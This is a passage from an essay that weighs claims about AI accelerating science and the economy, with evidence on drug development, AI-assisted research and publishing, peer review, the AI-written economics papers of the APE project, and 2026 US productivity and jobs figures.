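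Smith's description makes the result sound more physical than it is. The special alignment requires either complex numbers for the particles' momenta or a mathematical version of spacetime with two dimensions of time, so no particle collider could produce it. The result is still useful to theorists, and *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended it within weeks to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) confirms that the textbook answer of zero is right outside the special case.

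### How long it takes to develop a drug

Drug development is close to the other extreme. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues estimated how long each stage takes in the pharmaceutical industry. The last column below assumes that AI makes the three design stages ten times faster, which is generous because chemists spend much of that time making and testing molecules.

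| Stage | Years | Years with faster design |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Turning it into a promising candidate | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Refining the candidate | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phase 1 trial | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase 2 trial | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 trial | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Application, approval and launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
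| **Total** | **13.5** | **9.45** |

Development would go only about 1.4 times faster. Even if the design stages took no time, nine years would remain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives somewhat shorter times for the early trials, with several months for phase 1 and several months to two years for phase 2. It puts phase 3 at one to four years, since doctors need time to see whether patients get better and stay better.

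As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval, zasocitinib, is due for a decision in early 2027, but its discovery relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning, and people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) summarize the general situation in their headline, *AI is not yet driving drug development*. This record is little evidence about the models of 2026, though, because on the timetable above, a drug that one of them designed this year would not reach patients until the mid-2030s.

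### Finding new uses for existing drugs

Starting with drugs that doctors already use can save time, because their safety is well understood. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, May 2026) describes a Google system that does this, among other things. Co-Scientist is a team of agents built on Gemini models. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament of debates ranks the hypotheses.

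The main test was on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions to test in the laboratory, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. One of these, binimetinib, was already approved for melanoma and had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial on leukaemia patients who had received many previous treatments.

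The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It inhibited one line of leukaemia cells by half at an eighteenth of the concentration needed to do the same to non-cancerous cells. But of the other three lines, one was only slightly more sensitive than the non-cancerous cells, and two required about five and ten times the concentration that those cells did. A dose high enough to treat those two cancers would probably harm healthy cells first.

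Three out of five is hard to judge because the researchers did not also test drugs that the specialists had chosen without AI. A smaller study on liver scarring did include such a comparison. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the geneticist Gary Peltz picked two drugs himself and asked Co-Scientist for three more. Neither of his worked on human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did. This is encouraging but could easily be luck. If exactly two of five drugs work, three picked at random will include both 30% of the time.

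In another test, Co-Scientist took two days to explain how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread among many species of bacteria. Its top-ranked answer matched one that researchers had found in the laboratory but not yet published. The researchers had chosen the question, and they knew the answer was right only because they had done the experiments. Gottweis and colleagues warn that success in cells does not guarantee success in patients.

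Other systems handle more steps of the research cycle. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) describes a system that proposed an existing drug for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, then analysed the laboratory results and suggested follow-up experiments. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models to a robot scientist called Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the resulting system can choose questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results with little human help.

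### Can the slow part shrink too?

Optimists reply that the speed-up calculation holds the experiments fixed, while automation is making them faster as well. This makes a big difference to the arithmetic. In the example above, AI alone gives a factor of 2.5. Making the other 40% of the project four times faster, without AI, gives only 1.4. Doing both gives more than 9:

$$\frac{1}{0.4/4 + 0.6/100} \approx 9.4$$

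A factor of four is realistic for some work, given that Ginkgo's robots were about five times as fast as one person. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, also expects experiments to become much cheaper. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of his case, *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, people, space and equipment make up 95% of the cost in an ordinary laboratory, while ingredients make up 90% in an automated one, which gives ten times more data per dollar. Kelly has a financial interest in this case because he sells automated laboratories. The same summary attributes the protein result to running experiments day and night rather than to superior intelligence. That partly supports Smith, who strongly emphasises tirelessness, but the robots did most of the round-the-clock work.

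Automated laboratories still need a lot of human help. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that work around the clock on projects ranging from batteries to cancer therapies, while students fix faults remotely. In December, the chemistry company Molecule.one described a month-long project with Google in which AI helped choose a promising area of chemistry, plan the experiments, run them and analyse the results. *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the project would have failed without people. The company's chief executive said that laboratories are built around human workers, and that details nobody used to notice become obstacles when a machine takes over. General-purpose robots might eventually avoid this problem by working as people do.

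Simulation can replace some experiments. Working out a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold predicts it in minutes. In materials science, Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run complex simulations from start to finish, so that more scientists can use such simulations. But few other areas of biology have data as good as AlphaFold's, and nobody can yet simulate a whole patient well enough to skip a clinical trial.

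Choosing experiments more carefully reduces the number needed. In *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*, Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues (2025) worked on the same kind of protein production as Ginkgo, using a program that picks the recipes likely to be most informative. But fewer experiments don't always make a project faster. If each test takes a day, a laboratory that can run a thousand at once finishes in a day, while ten well-chosen tests that each depend on the last take ten days. Careful choice saves the most time when experiments are expensive or have to happen one after another, as clinical trials do.

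In drug development, AI may help more by picking better drugs than by speeding up the work. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass phase 3, so about 6% get through all three. If AI doubled the pass rate in phase 2, where companies first learn whether a drug seems to work, the share of drugs that get through all three phases would roughly double, even if trials took just as long. The early evidence is mixed. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% had passed phase 2, close to the historical average, though the sample was small.

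## Is science as a whole advancing faster?

Smith expects AI to end a long slowdown in research. He writes that before AI, discovery was "hitting a wall" because ideas kept getting more expensive to find.

### Why research had been slowing down

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat progress as the product of two factors:

$$\text{growth} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

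Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline in each researcher's contribution as about 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields and life expectancy.

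Chip research productivity falls 6.8% a year, so it halves about every ten years. An AI that doubled every chip researcher's productivity once, and then stopped improving, would offset only ten years of decline. A tenfold gain would offset about 33 years. AI could also do the work of additional researchers.

One reason for the decline may be the burden of knowledge. Another economist, Benjamin Jones, argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialising forces them to work in larger teams. His data on inventors showed all three trends. According to One Useful Thing's *And the great gears begin to turn*, half of all pioneering contributions now come after the age of 40. Smith cites the rising age of Nobel laureates as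 another sign, though he admits in a footnote that laureates may just be waiting longer for the prize.

Smith expects AI to lighten this burden by finding links between distant fields, and to take on problems that people neglect. One Noahpinion reader wasn't sure many people used AI to find such links yet. The reader mostly saw more basic uses, such as summarising log files or writing a simple program to analyse data.

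If Smith is right, researchers who use AI should read more widely and start leading projects sooner, and research should spread to neglected topics.

### Scientists who use AI publish more

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published by Hao, Xu and colleagues in January 2026, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to read titles and abstracts and identify research that used AI, and it found about 311,000 such papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for the others.

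AI papers covered a narrower range of topics, however. Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, then measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its most distant paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so researchers tended to work on the same popular results without building on each other's papers. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

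This doesn't establish that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and if they added to other research instead of replacing it, science would still cover more topics than before. It would narrow only if scientists abandoned other subjects for those rich in data. Most of the papers also used older forms of machine learning, and Hao and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of AI from differences between the scientists who adopt it and those who don't.

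Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots more directly in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To learn which words a chatbot tends to use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then looked for the same word choices in newer abstracts. After authors posted their first abstract that looked AI-assisted, their output rose relative to that of similar authors who had posted none, by 36% in an archive dominated by physics, mathematics and computing, 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences.

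If real progress rose as much as the number of papers, it would offset only four to seven years of decline at the chip industry's rate. Much of the increase in papers probably came from help with writing. The largest gains, 43% to 89%, went to scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write in English as a second language. The estimates may also be too high, because someone who is writing more papers has more chances to trigger the detector.

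The results on breadth slightly favour Smith. Researchers who adopted language models became 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and slightly less famous. This is compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because programs that analyse data are useful only where data exist, while a chatbot can help anyone find an obscure paper.

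AlphaFold provides the best evidence that AI can lead people to neglected problems. In July 2021 it gave biologists hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15% to 40%, relative to proteins that already had one. This also fits the explanation that researchers go where the data are, since AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none.

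### Did agents cause a boom in papers?

Kusumegi and colleagues' data end before agents became reliable, but economists have since tracked their own field. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) ran economics papers through a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged almost none from 2022. Among the latest papers, it flagged at least one 300-word passage in almost half of those from a large open archive, and in about a quarter of the working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leading American research organisation.

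The number of papers rose much less than AI's share of the writing. In June, Goldsmith-Pinkham found little evidence of a boom. His *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (2026) reports that by late September the number of working papers was growing substantially, but unevenly across outlets. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026) describes another study, based on research records and a survey of 227 economists. That study found only weak evidence that AI had raised the average economist's output.

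Agents now clean data and write code well, so economists might hire fewer research assistants for this work. *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten 2026) counted how many of 11,718 NBER papers thanked a research assistant. The share fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after it. About one paper in twenty disclosed using AI, far fewer than Goldsmith-Pinkham's detector suggests. Unclear rules may explain part of the difference, since 34 of the 50 top economics journals Wallsten checked had no AI disclosure policy of their own, only their publisher's. Wallsten adds that papers appear long after the research behind them, so his data may not show the effect of the newest tools.

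Artificial intelligence research looks much more like a boom. ICLR, one of the field's largest conferences, received about 20,000 submissions in 2026, and annual growth has reached 60%. But submissions were growing fast well before coding agents arrived, and the field has many new questions.

### The strain on peer review

Before a journal publishes a paper, other researchers review it, usually without pay. If every author writes 50% more papers, each must also review 50% more, or papers will get fewer or hastier reviews.

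Writing style has also become a less reliable sign of a paper's quality for reviewers. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, papers that showed no sign of AI were more likely to reach a journal or conference if their prose was more complex, perhaps because careful writers tend to be careful researchers. Among AI-assisted papers, complex prose went with a lower chance of publication. Reviewers' scores at ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would hurt many of the researchers whom chatbots help most.

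Made-up references are another sign of strain. A feature in Nature (2026) describes a sharp increase in untraceable references among nearly 18,000 computer science papers. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that a search of 2.5 million papers found nearly 3,000 in biomedicine with fake references. That is only about one in 800, but one study put the rate of fabricated citations in 2025 at more than 12 times the 2023 rate. A false reference is easy to catch, so a paper that contains one probably had little checking of any kind.

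Some authors don't seem to understand their own papers. Goldsmith-Pinkham mentions an attempt to interview the people who wrote ten ICLR submissions that the conference had rejected without full review. Only one group answered every question. The interviewers did not choose these papers at random, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Smith's worry about p-hacking has simple arithmetic behind it. By the usual standard, a test of an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of looking significant. Someone who tries 20 independent analyses has a 64% chance of at least one false success:

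$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

An agent can run 20 analyses in minutes. It can also invent a theory to fit whatever it finds, as a project described by Penn State showed. Researchers took 95 patterns that data mining had found in finance and asked Claude to write four papers about each, with a different hypothesis in each paper. The resulting 380 papers included introductions and citations. Someone who read only one of the four papers about a pattern would not know that Claude had just as easily explained it three other ways.

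### What became of the 1,000 economics papers?

Smith mentioned Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), a project run by David Yanagizawa-Drott at the University of Zurich. It has a serious purpose, because nobody ever rigorously evaluates most of the world's policies, as Big Muddy's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) notes. Agents find a policy to study, download public data, analyse them and write the paper, and other models referee it. Zampa's *Following the Crowd* (2026) reports that APE had produced 1,000 papers by 13 April.

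Most of the AI-written papers weren't very good. In a continuing tournament, an AI judge compares pairs of papers, some written by AI and some published by people in two leading journals. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, reports that the human papers won 83% of their matches. To find out why, Li had a model summarize each paper's question and approach in a paragraph, then had two other models, trained on past publication decisions, grade the idea. They gave the human ideas an average 47% chance of being exceptional and the AI ideas 17%. The gap in execution was smaller, with human papers scoring 4.38 out of 5 and AI papers 3.84. Li attributes about 71% of the overall difference to ideas.

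The AI papers were also very similar to one another. About 74% of them relied on difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. This method compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in places that didn't. The project's agents look for policy changes to study, so the setup probably encouraged this choice.

Li's comparison puts AI at a disadvantage, because journals that reject most submissions had already selected the human papers, while nobody had removed the worst of the AI papers. Seven of the 912 AI papers in the study beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. If those seven papers were correct, they would be a respectable couple of months' output for an economics department.

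Li's seven best papers may well contain severe errors. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an article in The Economist about an AI verifier that Yanagizawa-Drott and a colleague ran on 1,000 of the project's papers. It found errors in all of them and severe errors in 842. If severe errors were equally common among Li's seven, only about one would be free of them. The Economist also had a company called Refine check 100 random papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, and about ten had a grave error. The two checks used different methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

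Zampa's findings cast doubt on Smith's hope that AI will clear up neglected problems. Zampa compared each paper's abstract with 1.7 million others in economics to see how crowded its topic was. AI papers did better in the tournament when their topics were crowded, while human papers did about equally well regardless of crowding. If the AI judge simply preferred familiar subjects, it should have favoured human papers on those subjects too. But there were only 41 human papers, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

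The project met its target, but so far its papers seem to have been most useful for studying what AI does badly. Later systems try to prevent some of these failures. In August, the economist Jason Furman built one that turns a one-line topic into a finished paper. Furman (2026) explains in *AI-Generated Economics Papers* that the system writes and time-stamps its analysis plan before it sees any results, which makes p-hacking harder, and traces every number and quotation to its source. It has produced five public papers, which nobody has verified. One finds no detectable rise in household electricity prices after a data centre opens in a county.

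### Could AI slow science down?

In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that producing papers faster may slow progress. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by available measures, stayed constant or slowed. In one survey, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from later decades about as important as earlier ones, even though funding and staff had grown enormously.

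Smith agrees that research has slowed, but he blames the loss of easy discoveries and a shortage of researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor think the loss of easy discoveries explains at most part of the slowdown, because better tools and new fields keep bringing new questions within reach. They suspect that publishing too many papers slows science. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so when too many appear, they stick to the famous ones, and an unusual idea is unlikely to be noticed. Universities also reward frequent publication, which makes a risky project that might yield one paper in five years bad for a scientist's career. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, using AI to write more papers would not speed up science, because a shortage of papers is not what slows it.

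They also expect AI to make ideas more alike. A chatbot may suggest a better idea than a researcher would have had alone, but it may suggest much the same idea to thousands of others. They worry, too, that accurate predictions can lead scientists to keep a bad theory. Astronomers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth predicted the planets' movements well by adding small extra circles to their orbits, and they would never have learned from better predictions alone that the theory was wrong.

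The history doesn't prove that too many papers caused the slowdown. Bloom and colleagues argue that ideas are getting harder to find. If they're right, steady progress takes more researchers, who write more papers. That would produce the same figures, and extra help from AI would do good.

### Can AI do the checking too?

When Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that it dealt with the AI of July 2025, while the AI leaders it criticised were talking about much more capable future systems. AI's progress in mathematics since then supports the objection.

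A better reply is that the bottleneck also consists of mental work. Scientists are short of time to read, compare and check research, and AI can do more and more of this. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 published articles, using the articles' released data and code. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, though many of these may be trivial. In 923 cases it also extended the analysis in a way that fitted the article's aims. No human team could easily recheck so many articles, which supports Smith's view that speed and tirelessness matter.

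AI still has weaknesses in checking research. Abel Brodeur and colleagues found that teams led by older AI models reproduced only 37% of studies, far fewer than human teams, and that people with AI help were less likely to detect major errors than people without it. Newer models have done better. In research that The Economist describes, Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had AI redo 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. When the results differed, the AI and the original researchers were at fault about equally often, but with better models the researchers were at fault more often. Another experiment found that AI makes it easy to test a suspected flaw in economic theory but can't yet reliably replace a person who knows where to look for one.

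The reply doesn't remove Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about understanding. They describe how the mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about structures called foliations that graduate students stopped studying them, although plenty of interesting questions remained. AI could have the same effect on many fields at once. This matters more in pure mathematics than in medicine, where patients benefit from a drug that works even if nobody understands why. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction.

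### When would a real acceleration show up?

Most measures of progress respond slowly. The times below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time to register | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | months | growing fast in AI research, unevenly in economics |
| Famous open problems solved | months, if someone can check the answer | clear acceleration in mathematics |
| Share of new papers with serious errors | one to three years | no comparison with earlier years |
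| How often later research builds on a paper | about five years | too early to tell |
| Researchers needed for a given gain in chips, crops or health | about ten years | too early to tell |
| New drugs that reach patients | ten to fifteen years | too early to tell |
| Nobel Prizes | often more than twenty years | too early to tell |

The number of papers is the quickest measure of scientific progress but also the worst, because it can rise without any progress. Citations take longer to accumulate and can also mislead. One common index counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing its predecessors, and AlphaFold doesn't qualify. The number of solved problems is the best of the quick measures, but few sciences have an agreed list of open problems with answers that anyone can check.

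AlphaFold illustrates how long the wait can be. About five years after its predicted structures came out, Hill and Stein found no evidence that early drug development had turned to the newly accessible proteins, and laboratories were determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, compares AI in science to earlier technologies that took much longer to raise productivity than their champions had promised.

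In March, Smith thought it would be clear within a few months that AI had been a game-changer for science. Nine months later, this is clear in mathematics but not in science as a whole. It is clear that researchers in other fields use AI a great deal and that some publish more, but nobody has yet shown that important discoveries are arriving faster. Smith was more certain that the change would be clear within "a few years". That could still happen, though several of the measures in the table could not confirm it by 2029 even if the acceleration had already begun.

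## If superintelligence is here, why has the economy changed so little?

Nobody has yet shown that science as a whole is advancing faster, and everyday life has changed even less. Smith raised this problem himself in July 2026, writing that "'AGI', or 'ASI', or whatever you want to call it, is certainly here", but that people still drove to work, sat in front of a computer and collected a paycheck. AI had disrupted the work of mathematicians before that of truck drivers, and long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than ten years earlier.

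In March, Smith claimed only that superintelligence, as he defined it, had arrived. He set aside the question of AGI, which he thought might matter most for the economy. By July he was using "superintelligence" and "AGI" interchangeably, which makes it harder to explain why the economy has changed so little.

### The latest American figures

Economists look for the effects of a new technology mainly in labour productivity, the value of what people produce per hour of work. The US government first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% from July to September 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). On 8 December the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised that estimate to 4.9% (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). An annual rate shows how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted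 all year, so the revised figure means a rise of about 1.2% over the three months.

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But no major industry gained or lost many jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026).

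| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, July–September 2026, annual rate | 4.9% | 2.1% in the previous quarter |
| Productivity growth over the year to July–September 2026 | 2.4% | about 3% a year in the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s |
| Growth of the economy, July–September 2026, annual rate | 4.3% | 3.4% in the first estimate |
| Change in the number of jobs, November 2026 | −6,000 | +144,000 in October |
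| Unemployment rate, November 2026 | 4.0% | 4.1% in October |

These figures rule out a very large effect so far. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) describes people who expect superintelligence to transform the world soon after it arrives, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. At 2.2% a year, productivity grows nearly ninefold in a century. To grow that much in ten years, it would have to rise by about 24% a year, ten times as fast as it did over the past year.

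A modest effect could easily go unnoticed in the same figures. Suppose AI saves a third of the time on tasks that take up 3% of all working hours. That saves 1% of hours, which adds about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth if companies adopt it over two years. Revisions to productivity growth are often that large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate of growth over the past year that was slightly below the 2.2% average for the current business cycle. The revised estimate of 2.4% is slightly above it. The average is also uncertain, since the Bureau put it at 2.0% until March.

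Fast output growth with little hiring is what we would expect if AI were replacing workers, but there are other explanations. The economists quoted in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) point to strong spending and a slow-growing labour force, and none of them mentions AI. Layoffs were low. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the November losses to high interest rates and inflation. Productivity had also grown at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, before agents became reliable, so one strong quarter is weak evidence of their effect.

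The unemployment rate can miss some harm too, because it counts only people looking for work. A graduate who can't find a first job and goes back to university doesn't count as unemployed. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that 61.8% of adults had a job or were looking for one in November, but people stay out of the labour force for many reasons, such as retirement.

A better test would separate AI's effect from the ups and downs of the economy. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) recommends a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. Even that measure can't show whether a real improvement came from AI or from something else. To find out, researchers need to compare similar companies or occupations that use AI to different degrees.

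### Bottlenecks

Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, argues that many important problems persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. She writes about medical regulation, and at a dinner an employee of an AI company asked her why she bothered. She replied that clinical trials would hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI. She also said that builders have had the technology for better housing for decades, but homes are more expensive than ever because the obstacle is political.

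Her evidence comes mostly from medicine. The number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools became much more powerful, a pattern known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Trials take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug. Adaptimmune brought two new treatments for rare cancers to market but is still struggling to survive because the treatments cost so much to develop. Doctors saved an infant known as "baby KJ" with a gene-editing treatment made just for him, but they can't easily do the same for the next child. They have the science, but manufacturing costs too much, partly because of regulation.

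Eroom's law is the weakest of these examples. Drug companies may have found the easy drugs first, as researchers in other fields found the easy ideas first. In that case, better tools did help, but the remaining problems were harder. Teslo also notes that the decline has eased in the past decade. This is partly because genetics has made companies better at predicting which drugs will work, which is a gain from knowledge. It is also because companies moved towards cancers and rare diseases, for which approval is often easier, and this supports her view.

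The employee answered that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and could therefore win political arguments too. This might work on people who are mistaken about the facts. But a homeowner who opposes new flats because they would lower the value of her house may already understand the facts, and a better argument won't change her interests.

Smith's readers had a similar exchange. One was frustrated that AI had not yet produced super-light metals for aircraft or flexible solar panels that stick to anything. Another replied that climate change is more a problem of getting people to act together than of knowing what to do.

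### Diminishing returns and slow adoption

Sosin thinks superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental". Each improvement in reasoning is worth less than the one before, because reasoning can't supply new facts. This may explain why future models will add little in biology or economic policy. It explains the present less convincingly, because Sosin expects AI to be superb at most administrative work, which employs millions of people. On his account, offices should already be changing a great deal.

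Narayanan and Kapoor think a technology changes the economy only as fast as people find uses for it and reorganise their work. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, her piece with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra sums up one part of the argument. Systems such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions to learn from their failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

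In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He allowed that some future break, such as AI improving itself, could make his framework wrong. One of Smith's readers also argued for patience, since generative AI has been in wide use for four years and good for about one, and physical processes such as curing concrete still take time.

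Slow adoption is easy to confuse with a bottleneck, but it usually eases with time, while a bottleneck such as a bad rule can last for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor take both seriously. In November they announced a laboratory to study such obstacles, according to Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*. They too use clinical trials as their example, and ask whether people could redesign the trial process so that patients benefit from faster drug discovery.

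### Was the label wrong?

The simplest explanation is that superintelligence has not arrived. On the older definitions, so little change in the economy is good evidence of this. I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom both meant a machine that far surpasses people at practically all intellectual activities. Those activities include running a company, designing a faster clinical trial and working out how an office should use AI, so such a machine would be better than any person at removing many of the obstacles that supposedly hold it back.

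Slow adoption also doesn't adequately explain why a machine of that kind would have changed the economy so little. A company that hires a talented remote worker doesn't have to redesign its business first, because the new employee reads the documents, asks questions and learns the job. If AI could do the same, at lower cost and without sleep, thousands of companies would have a strong reason to use it immediately. They have to reorganise their work around today's AI largely because it can't yet fit in as a person does. Tests of whole jobs give more direct evidence of this. Claude Fable 5 matched a paid professional on only about one freelance project in six.

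How strong the evidence is depends on how long bottlenecks could restrain a real superintelligence. Suppose somebody starts with even odds that one exists. She thinks that if it did, there would be a 20% chance of the economy looking as ordinary as it does now, and a 95% chance if it didn't. Seeing an ordinary economy should then lower her estimate from 50% to about 17%:

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

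If Teslo persuades her that a quiet first year would be 70% likely even with a superintelligence, her estimate falls only to 42%. The numbers are invented, but anyone who believes strongly in bottlenecks has to give the economic evidence less weight. A company could also keep a superintelligence to itself, which would leave the rest of the economy almost unchanged.

None of this refutes Smith's March claim, because by his definition AI can be superintelligent and still be worse than people at much of their work. If so, it's not much of a puzzle that the economy has changed so little, since nobody should expect a machine that can't do most jobs to transform the job market. But Smith doesn't give this answer in July. He treats the lack of change as surprising, which it is only if AI is roughly as capable as the older definitions require.

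People who expected a sudden transformation can give the same answer. As Williams describes their view, superintelligence means systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every mental task. No such systems exist, so the lack of much economic change doesn't prove them wrong.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Bottlenecks | large gains where there are few rules; small ones elsewhere until somebody changes the rules |
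| Diminishing returns to intelligence | each better model adds less than the last, except in work such as coding and mathematics |
| Slow adoption | gains keep growing for years, even if AI stops improving |
| The label was wrong | modest gains until AI can do whole jobs, then much faster ones |

### What happened to software companies

Software is the best place to compare these predictions because programmers need no licence and a new app needs no clinical trial. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but the gains for users of ordinary software are harder to see. Their programs haven't improved nearly as fast as companies can now produce code.

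One reason is that writing code is only part of a software engineer's work. If it takes a third of an engineer's time and AI does it instantly, the engineer can finish at most 50% more projects. Somebody still has to find out what customers want, check that the program works and keep it running. Extra code also adds little value if users don't want the new features.

Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Willison quotes, think there is now enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches a certain level of ability. They add that most other professions are probably better protected than software, which has very few regulatory barriers. The official job figures fit this so far. Employment in professional and business services, which include much of the software industry, rose in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

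The gains are hard to see even where there is little regulation, which is evidence against blaming regulation alone. This fits better with slow adoption, and also with the view that AI isn't yet superintelligent in the older sense. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about layoffs therefore goes too far. Evidence from AI that does part of an engineer's job can't show what would happen if AI could do all of it. Williams cites estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024, which is at least eightfold growth per year, so experience from early 2026 may soon be out of date.

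The AI companies are a partial exception, because their product has visibly improved along with the amount of code. Williams also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast on benchmarks since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI.

### Machine minds as capital

Smith still expects large gains and describes three ways they could come about. All three depend on a computer's speed, scale and memory rather than on better judgement, so they could work even if the ceiling hypothesis is true.

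The first is that people can build more machine minds. A company that wants more AI can build another data centre, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling and which nobody knows how to raise much. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is a good example, since no university could have hired 10,000 mathematicians for four days. He expects robots, helped by better batteries, to do the same for physical work. A data centre the size of a football field could control even a robot the size of an ant.

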